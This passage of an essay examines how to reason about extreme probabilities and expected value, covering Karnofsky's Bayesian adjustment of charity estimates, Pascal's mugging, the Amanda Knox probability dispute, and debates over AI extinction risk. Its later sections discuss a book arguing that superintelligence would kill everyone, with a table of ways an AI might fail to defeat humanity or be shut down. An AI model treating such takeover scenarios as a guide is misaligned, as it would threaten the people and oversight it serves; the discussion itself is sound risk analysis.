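Independent estimates that agree can restore some of the lost value, because their average has a smaller error. A single estimate of 2 with an error of 2 is adjusted to 0.4, but four such estimates, if independent, are together adjusted to 1. This is the formal reason Karnofsky prefers charities that look good from several unrelated angles.

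Yudkowsky objected to the example in which 10 becomes 5. If the prior and the error were both right, an estimate that high would turn up less than once in a trillion times. Someone who sees one should suspect that the prior or the error is wrong, rather than settle on a value of 5 that neither supports. Another commenter took the charts as artificial illustrations. Even so, Yudkowsky's objection holds when the formula is used in practice, because the adjusted value is only as good as the model that produced it. Alexander made the same point about election models. The objection doesn't apply to the example with an error of 10, since an estimate of 10 is unremarkable when the error is that large.

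### The mugger's offer

Karnofsky also offered the adjustment as an answer to Pascal's mugging, the problem that had led to Alexander's argument about the collider. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than 3↑↑↑3, which is itself a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes.

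The difficulty arises because a standard formal way of setting priors halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 takes few bits to describe, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the threat's probability shrinks. The expected-value calculation then favors paying, however implausible the threat is. Yudkowsky said he would rather question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution.

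Karnofsky supposes that someone claims an action is worth *X*, on so little evidence that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2*X*. The error then has a standard deviation of *X*. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the adjusted value is *X* / (*X*² + 1). For large claims this is just under 1/*X*, so a threat to harm 100 people counts for less than a threat to harm one.

He contrasts this with a more common reply that even if the analysis is 99.99% likely to be wrong, the remaining 0.01% chance that it is right still makes the action worthwhile. The action then has a value of 0.0001*X*, which a mugger can make as large as they like.

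| Claimed value *X* | After a 99.99% discount | Adjusted, normal prior | Adjusted, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 | 0.95 |

For claims below 100, the 99.99% discount is harsher than Karnofsky's adjustment. Its weakness is that it stays the same no matter how extravagant the claim is.

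### Thick tails

The last column of the table, which is not in Karnofsky's post, repeats his calculation using a Cauchy distribution of scale 1 as the prior. This is a bell-shaped curve with much thicker tails than the normal. Under the Cauchy prior, about 3% of actions are worth more than 10, compared with about one in 10²³ under the normal prior. As *X* grows, the adjusted value levels off near 0.95 instead of falling toward zero, so a mugger still gains nothing by naming a bigger number but no longer loses by it.

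The Cauchy prior is roughly the borderline case among symmetrical priors. With thinner tails, the adjusted value falls to zero as the claim grows, and with thicker tails it rises without limit. Priors based on the length of a description have far thicker tails, which is why the mugging works on someone who uses them. Karnofsky's result depends partly on assuming that enormous effects are extremely rare, although he wrote that it was "simply a function of" the estimate's enormous possible error.

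A LessWrong contributor who writes as steven0461 attacked that assumption in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). One example was the search for asteroids. An impact like the one linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, a one-in-a-million chance per century. Astronomers ruled out an imminent one for roughly $100 million, or about $10,000 for each present-day life saved in expectation. International aid saved a life for about $1,000. But the search also protected future generations, and if humanity's whole future is worth ten times as much as everyone now alive, the two were about equally good per dollar. Anyone who values the future much more than that must rate the search far above ordinary charity, yet a normal prior assigns almost no probability to cost-effectiveness that high.

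Karnofsky also warned against adjusting twice. If the person estimating a charity's value has already lowered the figure because it looked too good to be true, a donor who then applies the full adjustment counts the same prior twice.

Karnofsky replied to such criticisms in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014). He said he had never thought the adjustment ruled out charities working against catastrophes, and he denied his conclusions needed a normal distribution. If an estimate is so uncertain that it is nearly flat across the range where the prior lies, it will barely move the prior, whatever the prior's shape. But he worked with medians because very thick tails gave unrealistically high means. An expected value is a mean, so using medians avoids the hardest case. He said his qualitative points also held for means but did not work out an example.

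### Yudkowsky's second attempt

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky tried a solution he credited to the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can ever decide the fate of *N* others, so the prior probability of being one of them should be no more than roughly 1 in *N*. This penalty on the prior cancels the size of the stakes, so how seriously to take the mugger depends on the evidence and not on the number of lives. The resulting prior has the same kind of tail as a Cauchy distribution, and its effect is similar.

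But the prior may now be too small for any evidence to overcome. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky, and the listener still refuses to believe that five dollars could save 10^(10^100) people, because human senses could never take in enough evidence. If the spectacle is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, however, paying has an expected value of about a billion lives. A listener who updates correctly should then hand over the money while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found that unsatisfying, because if the sky really opened, he would conclude that he had been wrong to set the prior so low.

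The mugger also uses Yudkowsky's 2008 test for certainty against him, asking whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong about only one. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't, but he refuses to raise the probability for that reason. If fallibility justified raising the probability of every claim, the probabilities of incompatible claims would add up to more than 1. The rule that every theory of how the world will end deserves one chance in 1,000 had failed for the same reason.

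### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, answered Karnofsky in the comments on GiveWell's blog (2011). He agreed that donors should adjust their estimates. If someone scores 150 on an IQ test, the best guess for their next score is lower, because 150 is far above the average of 100. Ord said his organization had been making such adjustments informally for years and pointed to *Probing the Improbable*, his paper on flawed safety arguments.

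Karnofsky doubted that Giving What We Can agreed. It had published a claim that charities treating certain parasitic diseases were "about 100 times more effective" than typical health programs in poor countries, apparently without adjustment. Karnofsky also said that Ord's paper used a method he opposed when it allowed for a 90% chance that its own argument was wrong. He thought this resembled the 99.99% discount, which makes an aggressive claim look conservative.

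Ord replied that his method was consistent with Bayesian probability but did not use a normal or log-normal prior, and that neither prior was right for the mugging or for the case in his paper. (A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm is normally distributed.) He didn't give his reasons, saying they would take the discussion off topic. Karnofsky answered that such priors were more reasonable for these cases than Ord thought, and that most of his own arguments did not depend on them.

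Ord had the stronger argument about his own paper. A safety argument is either sound or flawed, so averaging over those two possibilities is reasonable, and the probability of disaster cannot exceed 1 however bad the flaw. Karnofsky's complaint applies when a claim can be arbitrarily large and the discount applied to it does not grow with its size.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the result depends on the spread of the prior. He assumed that a figure of $100 per life saved described a charity in the top 5% of those treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. If the middle 95% of those charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one would spend about $4,500 per life saved. If they differed by a factor of only 10, it would spend about $260. Barry later noticed that he had not adjusted the $100 figure for error.

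### Whether to calculate at all

Amodei thought that the debate about priors missed the main issue. He wrote in the same thread that maximizing expected value might be the right goal, but that writing down probabilities and payoffs often meant working at the wrong level of abstraction, like explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. People can see that promoting the rule of law in a country does good, even though nobody can calculate its value. He had intended the adjustment to show that explicit estimates mislead, and did not expect it to produce usable figures.

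Jonah Sinick, who later worked at GiveWell, replied that the best philanthropic projects might be many times better than the rest, and that intuition often misses differences of that size. A later commenter cited research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which very simple formulas predicted outcomes better than experts' overall judgment. This finding is a serious challenge to Karnofsky's claim that formalizing his prior could make it much less accurate than his gut feeling. Karnofsky answered that a simple weighted score is very different from an expected-value calculation full of guesses. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that his gut feeling was accurate.

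In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky restated his view without the mathematics. Sequence thinking combines best guesses in a single model and accepts the result. Cluster thinking consults several models and limits the influence of the shakiest ones. In his example, one charity vaccinates children and another does research that might help humanity to colonize space. A sequence thinker cuts the second charity's estimated value by 95%, then 75%, 80% and 95%, which reduces it by a factor of 8,000, and still prefers that charity because the original estimate was so large. A cluster thinker gives a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times better.

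Karnofsky admitted that this could look strange, because it might give a charity's good management as much weight as the claim that a rival's goal is 200 billion times as important. He defended it by arguing that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let any one dominate.

Christian Smith, who had worked on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, accepted most of Karnofsky's conclusions but not his description of them. Smith argued on Coverage Critic that the adjustment suits organizations with long records of estimates and results, which most philanthropists lack. He thought that unless Karnofsky could describe his prior and do the calculation, he was using ordinary critical thinking and should not call it Bayesian. Smith had tried to estimate the probability of whole-brain emulation, the copying of a human mind onto a computer, within his lifetime. He thought of 1 in 10,000,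 then 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000. A prior made of such guesses may be as unreliable as the estimate it is supposed to correct.

### Karnofsky and Alexander compared

Karnofsky and Alexander both adjust an argument's result toward a prior, and adjust it more the less they trust the argument. In Alexander's collider example, the argument puts the probability of disaster below the prior, so doubting the argument raises that probability. In Karnofsky's examples, the estimate is far above what charities usually achieve, so doubting the estimate lowers the expected benefit.

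Alexander can use a fixed chance of error because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If an argument is 1% likely to be flawed, allowing for this can change the final probability by at most one percentage point. Benefits have no upper limit, so multiplying an estimated benefit by a fixed chance that the estimate is right can still give an enormous expected value.

The two kinds of doubt can conflict within one decision. Suppose a charity might save 10⁵⁰ future lives, but the donor's model gives it a negligible chance of success. A donor who distrusts the model may refuse to assign a probability below one in a million, which makes the expected value 10⁴⁴ lives. Karnofsky said he had seen people reason this way, and he objected that they were turning confusion about a probability into confidence about what to do. In his view, the donor should apply the doubt to the expected value of the donation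 as a whole.

Alexander's argument doesn't support the donor either, since he never proposed a minimum probability for every claim. The outside probability depends on the chance of success if the model is wrong, and his lottery example shows why that chance may still be tiny. As with Bob's ticket, doubting the model gives little reason to think that this donation rather than another would save the 10⁵⁰ lives.

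## Three disputes over extreme probabilities: a murder verdict, a tiny estimate and a near-certain forecast

Because an argument might be wrong, Karnofsky's donor made it a rule not to assign any probability below one in a million. A murder trial had already led LessWrong users to argue over such a rule in January 2010, eleven months before Alexander's post.

### The Knox verdict

In December 2009 an Italian court found Amanda Knox, an American student, guilty of murdering her British roommate. The LessWrong contributor komponisto asked readers to look into the case online and give probabilities of guilt for Knox, her boyfriend Raffaele Sollecito and a third defendant, Rudy Guédé. In *The Amanda Knox Test* (2009), komponisto gave about 0.001 for Knox and Sollecito and at least 0.999 for Guédé.

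Some readers doubted that anyone could be so sure after a few hours on the internet. One asked for a calculation that would put the chance of Guédé's innocence below one in 1,000 without treating everything online as certain. Komponisto backed down and changed the probability of guilt to 0.01, or 0.1 at most, for Knox and Sollecito, and to 0.99 for Guédé.

In *Advancing Certainty* (2010), komponisto argued that fear of overconfidence had led rationalists to overcorrect. Komponisto mainly objected to Yudkowsky's test of making a million statements as safe as "the LHC will not destroy the world". Komponisto thought the image misleading because a probability measures the strength of the evidence, and anyone who talks for months without sleep will make mistakes however strong the evidence is. Komponisto preferred to imagine someone programming a computer with their whole model of the world, feeding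 it the evidence from thousands of trials, and counting the wrong verdicts.

Using the computer prevents errors from fatigue but not from bad assumptions. If the programmer trusts confessions too much, the program will give them too much weight in every verdict that depends on one. One commenter imagined a million copies of themselves, each answering a single question, and still expected to be very overconfident in tens of thousands of cases.

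Komponisto's better argument was that doubt needs reasons as much as belief does. People who distrust precise calculations often cite Lord Kelvin, the physicist whose figures seemed to rule out evolution by natural selection. Komponisto argued that once physicists know why Kelvin went wrong, his failure gives them less reason to doubt their own work.

A commenter answered that someone who makes one error in 100,000 calculations should not give probabilities below one in 100,000. Komponisto asked whether surveys of overconfidence should then make physicists raise their estimate to 0.01 for the chance that a marble statue will wave its arm. Another commenter said that anyone who saw a statue wave should suspect an elaborate prank with a sawn-off arm before any stranger explanation, and put the chance of such a prank at perhaps one in a million. The outside probability of seeing a statue wave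 is therefore far higher than physics implies but far below 0.01.

Komponisto and Alexander argued about this that December in the comments on Alexander's post. Komponisto described being intimidated into abandoning 0.001 by people who treated it as too confident whatever the evidence. Komponisto also admitted to having written as if participants who had read about a controversial conviction for a few minutes should have reached 0.001 too, and said they should have answered 0.1 or 0.3.

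Alexander did not believe that komponisto could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once, even with a computer doing the hard work. Kelvin, too, may have known about his predecessors' mistakes and planned not to repeat them. Alexander proposed that he and komponisto answer questions such as whether Canada is larger than the Mediterranean Sea, state their confidence, and compare scores based on log odds. He had taken a similar test the day before and missed two of ten questions at 96% confidence.

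That result is only mild evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated person would miss two or more out of ten about 6% of the time. Testing a figure like 0.001 takes hundreds of questions. Someone who is wrong 1% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of answering 300 without a mistake, so a perfect score on 300 would be some evidence of a lower error rate. But a good score on geography would be little evidence of accuracy about murder trials. Another commenter suggested a fairer standard: komponisto would only have to be right about the trials he or she had picked out as obvious. SquallMage failed that standard when he accepted 51 as readily as 47.

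The courts eventually agreed with komponisto about Knox. In *What Not To Do When Your Roommate Is Murdered In Italy*, Duncan (2017) recounts that Knox served four years in prison before her acquittal, that a court convicted her again in her absence, and that Italy's Supreme Court then exonerated her and issued its final opinion in September 2015. If she was innocent, komponisto reached the right conclusion but did not necessarily assign the right probability. A credence of 0.001 in her guilt makes her innocence only 1.11 times as probable as a credence of 0.1 does, a difference of about half a decibel. Some of the survey answers were also very rough. In *Amanda Knox*, a LessWrong follow-up to the survey, one participant explained that 0.95 and 0.05 just stood for "pretty damn sure" and "pretty damned unlikely".

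Komponisto quoted Yudkowsky's million statements as the typical worry, which is direct evidence that the 2008 discussion shaped this dispute. Alexander's post came too late to have caused the pressure that komponisto described. Psychological research on overconfidence, which commenters also used against komponisto, might have produced the same caution without Yudkowsky or Alexander. LessWrong lists 13 posts and comments that link to *Advancing Certainty*, ten of them from 2010 and the latest from August 2025.

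### Matthews's zeros

In 2015 Alexander used similar reasoning against a much smaller number. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist, had attended an effective altruism conference and was dismayed by how many people there ranked the danger from AI above global poverty. Some told him that even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh anything aid could do, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future. Matthews objected that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything" (reprinted in Ball, 2021, *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*). His example was a wizard who asks for $10 to cast a spell that will prevent human extinction.

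Matthews also questioned the probabilities. A $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, might cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷ and so save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or it might cut the chance by about 10⁻⁶⁵ and save practically nobody. He wrote that he didn't "have any faith that we understand these risks with enough precision" to know which.

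In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander replied that "nothing is ever 10^-66 and you should never use that number". (He read Matthews's figure as 10⁻⁶⁶, and later as 10⁻⁶⁷, though Matthews's multiplication implies 10⁻⁶⁵.) For comparison, he imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. A tornado picks the researcher up, a meteorite knocks him onto a roof, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper lands on his face, reporting a tied election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders and the numbers of a lottery he has just won for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplied the probabilities of these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵.

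The story illustrates how small the number is, but it also contradicts the slogan, since it describes something with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵. Alexander had allowed in 2010 that a sufficiently detailed claim can deserve such a figure, but "This donation will help" has hardly any details. His estimate of one in 10,000 for a Trump–Sanders election, one of the events in the story, was also shaky. Within a year, Trump had won the Republican nomination and Sanders had come second in the Democratic race.

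A week later Alexander disputed a less extreme figure. Some people had complained that an online calculator would not let them enter a chance below 0.01% for dangerous superintelligence within a century. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI at one in a million or less. Alexander answered that a million predictions of that kind would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*, and the forecaster could be wrong only once. He also described specific ways the forecast could fail. For example, if genetic engineering has a 1% chance of producing people far cleverer than anyone alive, and they would have a 1% chance of building such an AI, that route alone gives a chance of one in 10,000.

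The genetic engineering example is the better argument, because it gives a reason for the doubt, as komponisto had demanded. Alexander also had survey evidence about his own readers. Of about 1,400 LessWrong users, some 80 were at least 99.9% sure that intelligent aliens live elsewhere in the galaxy, and about 170 were at least as sure that none do, so at least 32% of those 250 people were wrong.

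None of this quite answers Matthews, who never estimated the chance at 10⁻⁶⁵. He gave that figure as an example of a number that the evidence could not rule out, as a commenter pointed out under Carey (2015), *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. On the commenter's reading, researchers have about as much evidence for a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ as for any other tiny positive number.

Expected value calculations don't require the precision Matthews asked for. Someone who gives equal credence to 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁵ should use the average, 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which still gives an expected 5 × 10³⁴ lives saved. But the same arithmetic favors paying the wizard, so it relies on the reasoning Matthews was attacking. Alexander said the AI risk movement rarely used that reasoning and did not depend on it, and Carey said MIRI had rejected it years earlier. In that case, the argument for donating has to rest on a chance of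 success large enough to matter without assuming that 10⁵² lives are at stake.

The averaging also assumes that the donation can only help, but Matthews suspected that more AI research might bring the catastrophe closer. If a donation is about as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, whether its expected value is positive or negative depends on a tiny difference between two guesses, and Matthews was right to ask for precision.

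Carey argued that Matthews had given reasons for uncertainty and treated them as reasons for extreme doubt. Someone who is unsure whether AI safety research can work should give a probability closer to 50%. That may be fair for the field as a whole, but $1,000 funds only a very small part of it. Carey also quoted an estimate that a volunteer has between a one in 100,000 and a one in 10 million chance of swinging a US presidential election, and nobody dismisses that chance as a Pascal's mugging. Vote totals support that estimate, but donors to AI research had no comparable data. Alexander's asteroid example was harder for Matthews to answer, because astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact fairly well and the argument from future generations applies to asteroids as well as to AI.

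As Ord and colleagues had done for the collider, Bostrom argued that allowing for a flawed analysis can raise the probability of catastrophes in general. But this doesn't show that a particular donation would prevent one. Bostrom allowed for error in his estimate of the size of the future by giving it "a mere 1% chance of being correct". Karnofsky had objected to fixed discounts of this kind, and dividing 10⁵² by 100 makes little difference.

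Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" to dismiss AI. He had relied too much on mainstream institutions, which showed no alarm, and had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He did not return to the argument about tiny probabilities, and his change of mind doesn't settle it, because AI can be as important as he now believes without anyone knowing how much $1,000 would change the risk.

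### Whether 99% is special

AGB, an Effective Altruism Forum contributor with a background in finance, questioned a common argument for expecting a very long future. The argument was that nobody can be more than 99% confident that humanity will last less than a billion years. AGB suspected that the 99% threshold came from the habit of counting in percent. People in finance use basis points (hundredths of a percent) and might as easily have chosen 99.99%.

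AGB then showed how to justify confidence above 99%. Civilization is about 10,000 years old. Suppose it has a 50% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, then a 50% chance of lasting 20,000 more, then 40,000, and so on. Reaching a billion years takes between 16 and 17 of these steps, so the chance of lasting that long is about 0.001%.

Another contributor replied that extinction can be broken up in the same way. Alice, Bob and billions of others would all have to die for humanity to die out next year, but a single disaster could kill them all. Similarly, a single cause could make every year safe. The contributor thought the burden of proof grows as confidence approaches 100%, and gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving a billion years. As an analogy, the contributor cited computers, which carry out trillions of operations without an error that spoils the result, although people once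 seriously debated whether that was possible.

A further reply cited Ord and colleagues and gave the example of someone taking a coin from their pocket and flipping it 30 times. If the coin is fair, the chance of 30 heads is about one in a billion. But if there is even a one in 10,000 chance that the coin has two heads, the overall chance of 30 heads is at least one in 10,000. On this view, the allowance for model error should depend on how much of what one believes about the world would have to be wrong. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, physicists would have to be wrong about fundamental physics, whereas a very long future is consistent with everything they know.

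AGB answered that extreme numbers have to appear somewhere. To last a billion years, humanity must survive a million millennia in a row. If its chance of surviving each one is at most 99.99%, its chance of surviving them all is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Anyone who gives humanity a 50% chance of lasting that long must therefore be much more than 99.99% sure about most of those millennia. AGB accepted that this could be reasonable, because a civilization that had already lasted 500 million years would have proved durable.

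A participant offered a simple model in which each individual's number of descendants follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.1. A line that starts with one person then has about an 18% chance of lasting forever, because the risk of dying out shrinks as the line grows. The participant conceded that the model was too optimistic, since it leaves out crises that hit everyone at once.

AGB was right that a choice of units cannot justify a threshold. An error rate might, since it is the same in any unit. Another participant guessed that decent forecasters who feel completely sure about a new, well-defined question are wrong between 0.1% and 5% of the time. This participant put their own error rate slightly under 1%, including questions they had misread. They still gave less than 0.1% to human extinction this century from nuclear war or climate change. They treated the error rate as weak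 evidence, which the details of a question could outweigh.

### The charge turned on Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky, who in 2008 had doubted that anyone could be 99.99% sure that 53 is prime, was later accused of overconfidence himself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. One critic, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, listed five things that might prevent this.

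| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance, if the earlier ones fail | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near-misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog called a 2.6% risk of this kind insanely high, but saw no grounds for near-certainty. Even if each of the five safeguards had a 90% chance of failing, there would be only a 59% chance that all of them failed. For that overall chance to reach 95%, each safeguard would need about a 99% chance of failing.

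An alignment researcher named Max replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this was what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People split an event into stages, give each a middling probability, and get a small product. They overlook other routes to the event and don't adjust each probability enough for the assumption that earlier stages went badly. The method can also make disaster look likely, since a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years implies a 63% chance of dying from it within the century. AGB's sixteen or seventeen coin tosses are open to the same criticism. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy, had made each figure conditional on the earlier failures, and had counted deliberate misuse of AI separately, at about 8%.

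Max also argued that critics had misread the book. Its thesis is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, and the book does not say readers should be more than 90% confident of that thesis. Max thought a newcomer who finished the book as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake, because the authors' pessimism came from years of searching for solutions without success.

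The distinction matters when applied to Bentham's Bulldog's own numbers. *The title is reasonable*, another defense of the book, takes "it" to mean an AI that can defeat humanity and whose makers understand it about as poorly as people understand AI today. Four of the five safeguards then don't count against the title, because its condition is not met if nobody builds such an AI, if people stop in time, if they find better methods or if the AI is too weak. The remaining safeguard is ordinary training, which Bentham's Bulldog gave a 30% chance of failing. That is more than ten times the 2.6% in the review, but still far from near-certainty.

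But the distinction does not excuse the authors' confidence. People who state something without qualification imply that they are sure of it, and the book's online supplement calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a superintelligent AI kills everyone. The supplement also denies that the title expresses complete certainty, and compares the title to a warning shouted at a friend about to drink poison. But doctors have records of how often a poison kills, and nobody has such records for superintelligence.

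Max suggested that Bentham's Bulldog was arguably the more confident party. A 2.6% risk means 97.4% confidence that this catastrophe will not happen, or about 16 decibels, while 95% confidence that it will happen is only about 13. Bentham's Bulldog had considered the chance of being wrong, using a calculation much like Alexander's. Someone who estimates the risk at 1% might give 90% credence to that figure, 2% to a figure of 30% and 8% to a figure of zero, which makes the combined risk 1.5%. When someone's estimate is low, even a small chance that the pessimists are right can raise it more than a larger chance of no risk lowers it.

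An earlier post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, tried to judge Yudkowsky's confidence by his record. In 1999 he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The post acknowledges that it picked out bad predictions and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first. Selected failures can't be used to calculate an error rate, but they do show that he had been very confident about a transformative technology before and had been wrong, which makes it hard to defend a tiny value for P(flawed) in his case.
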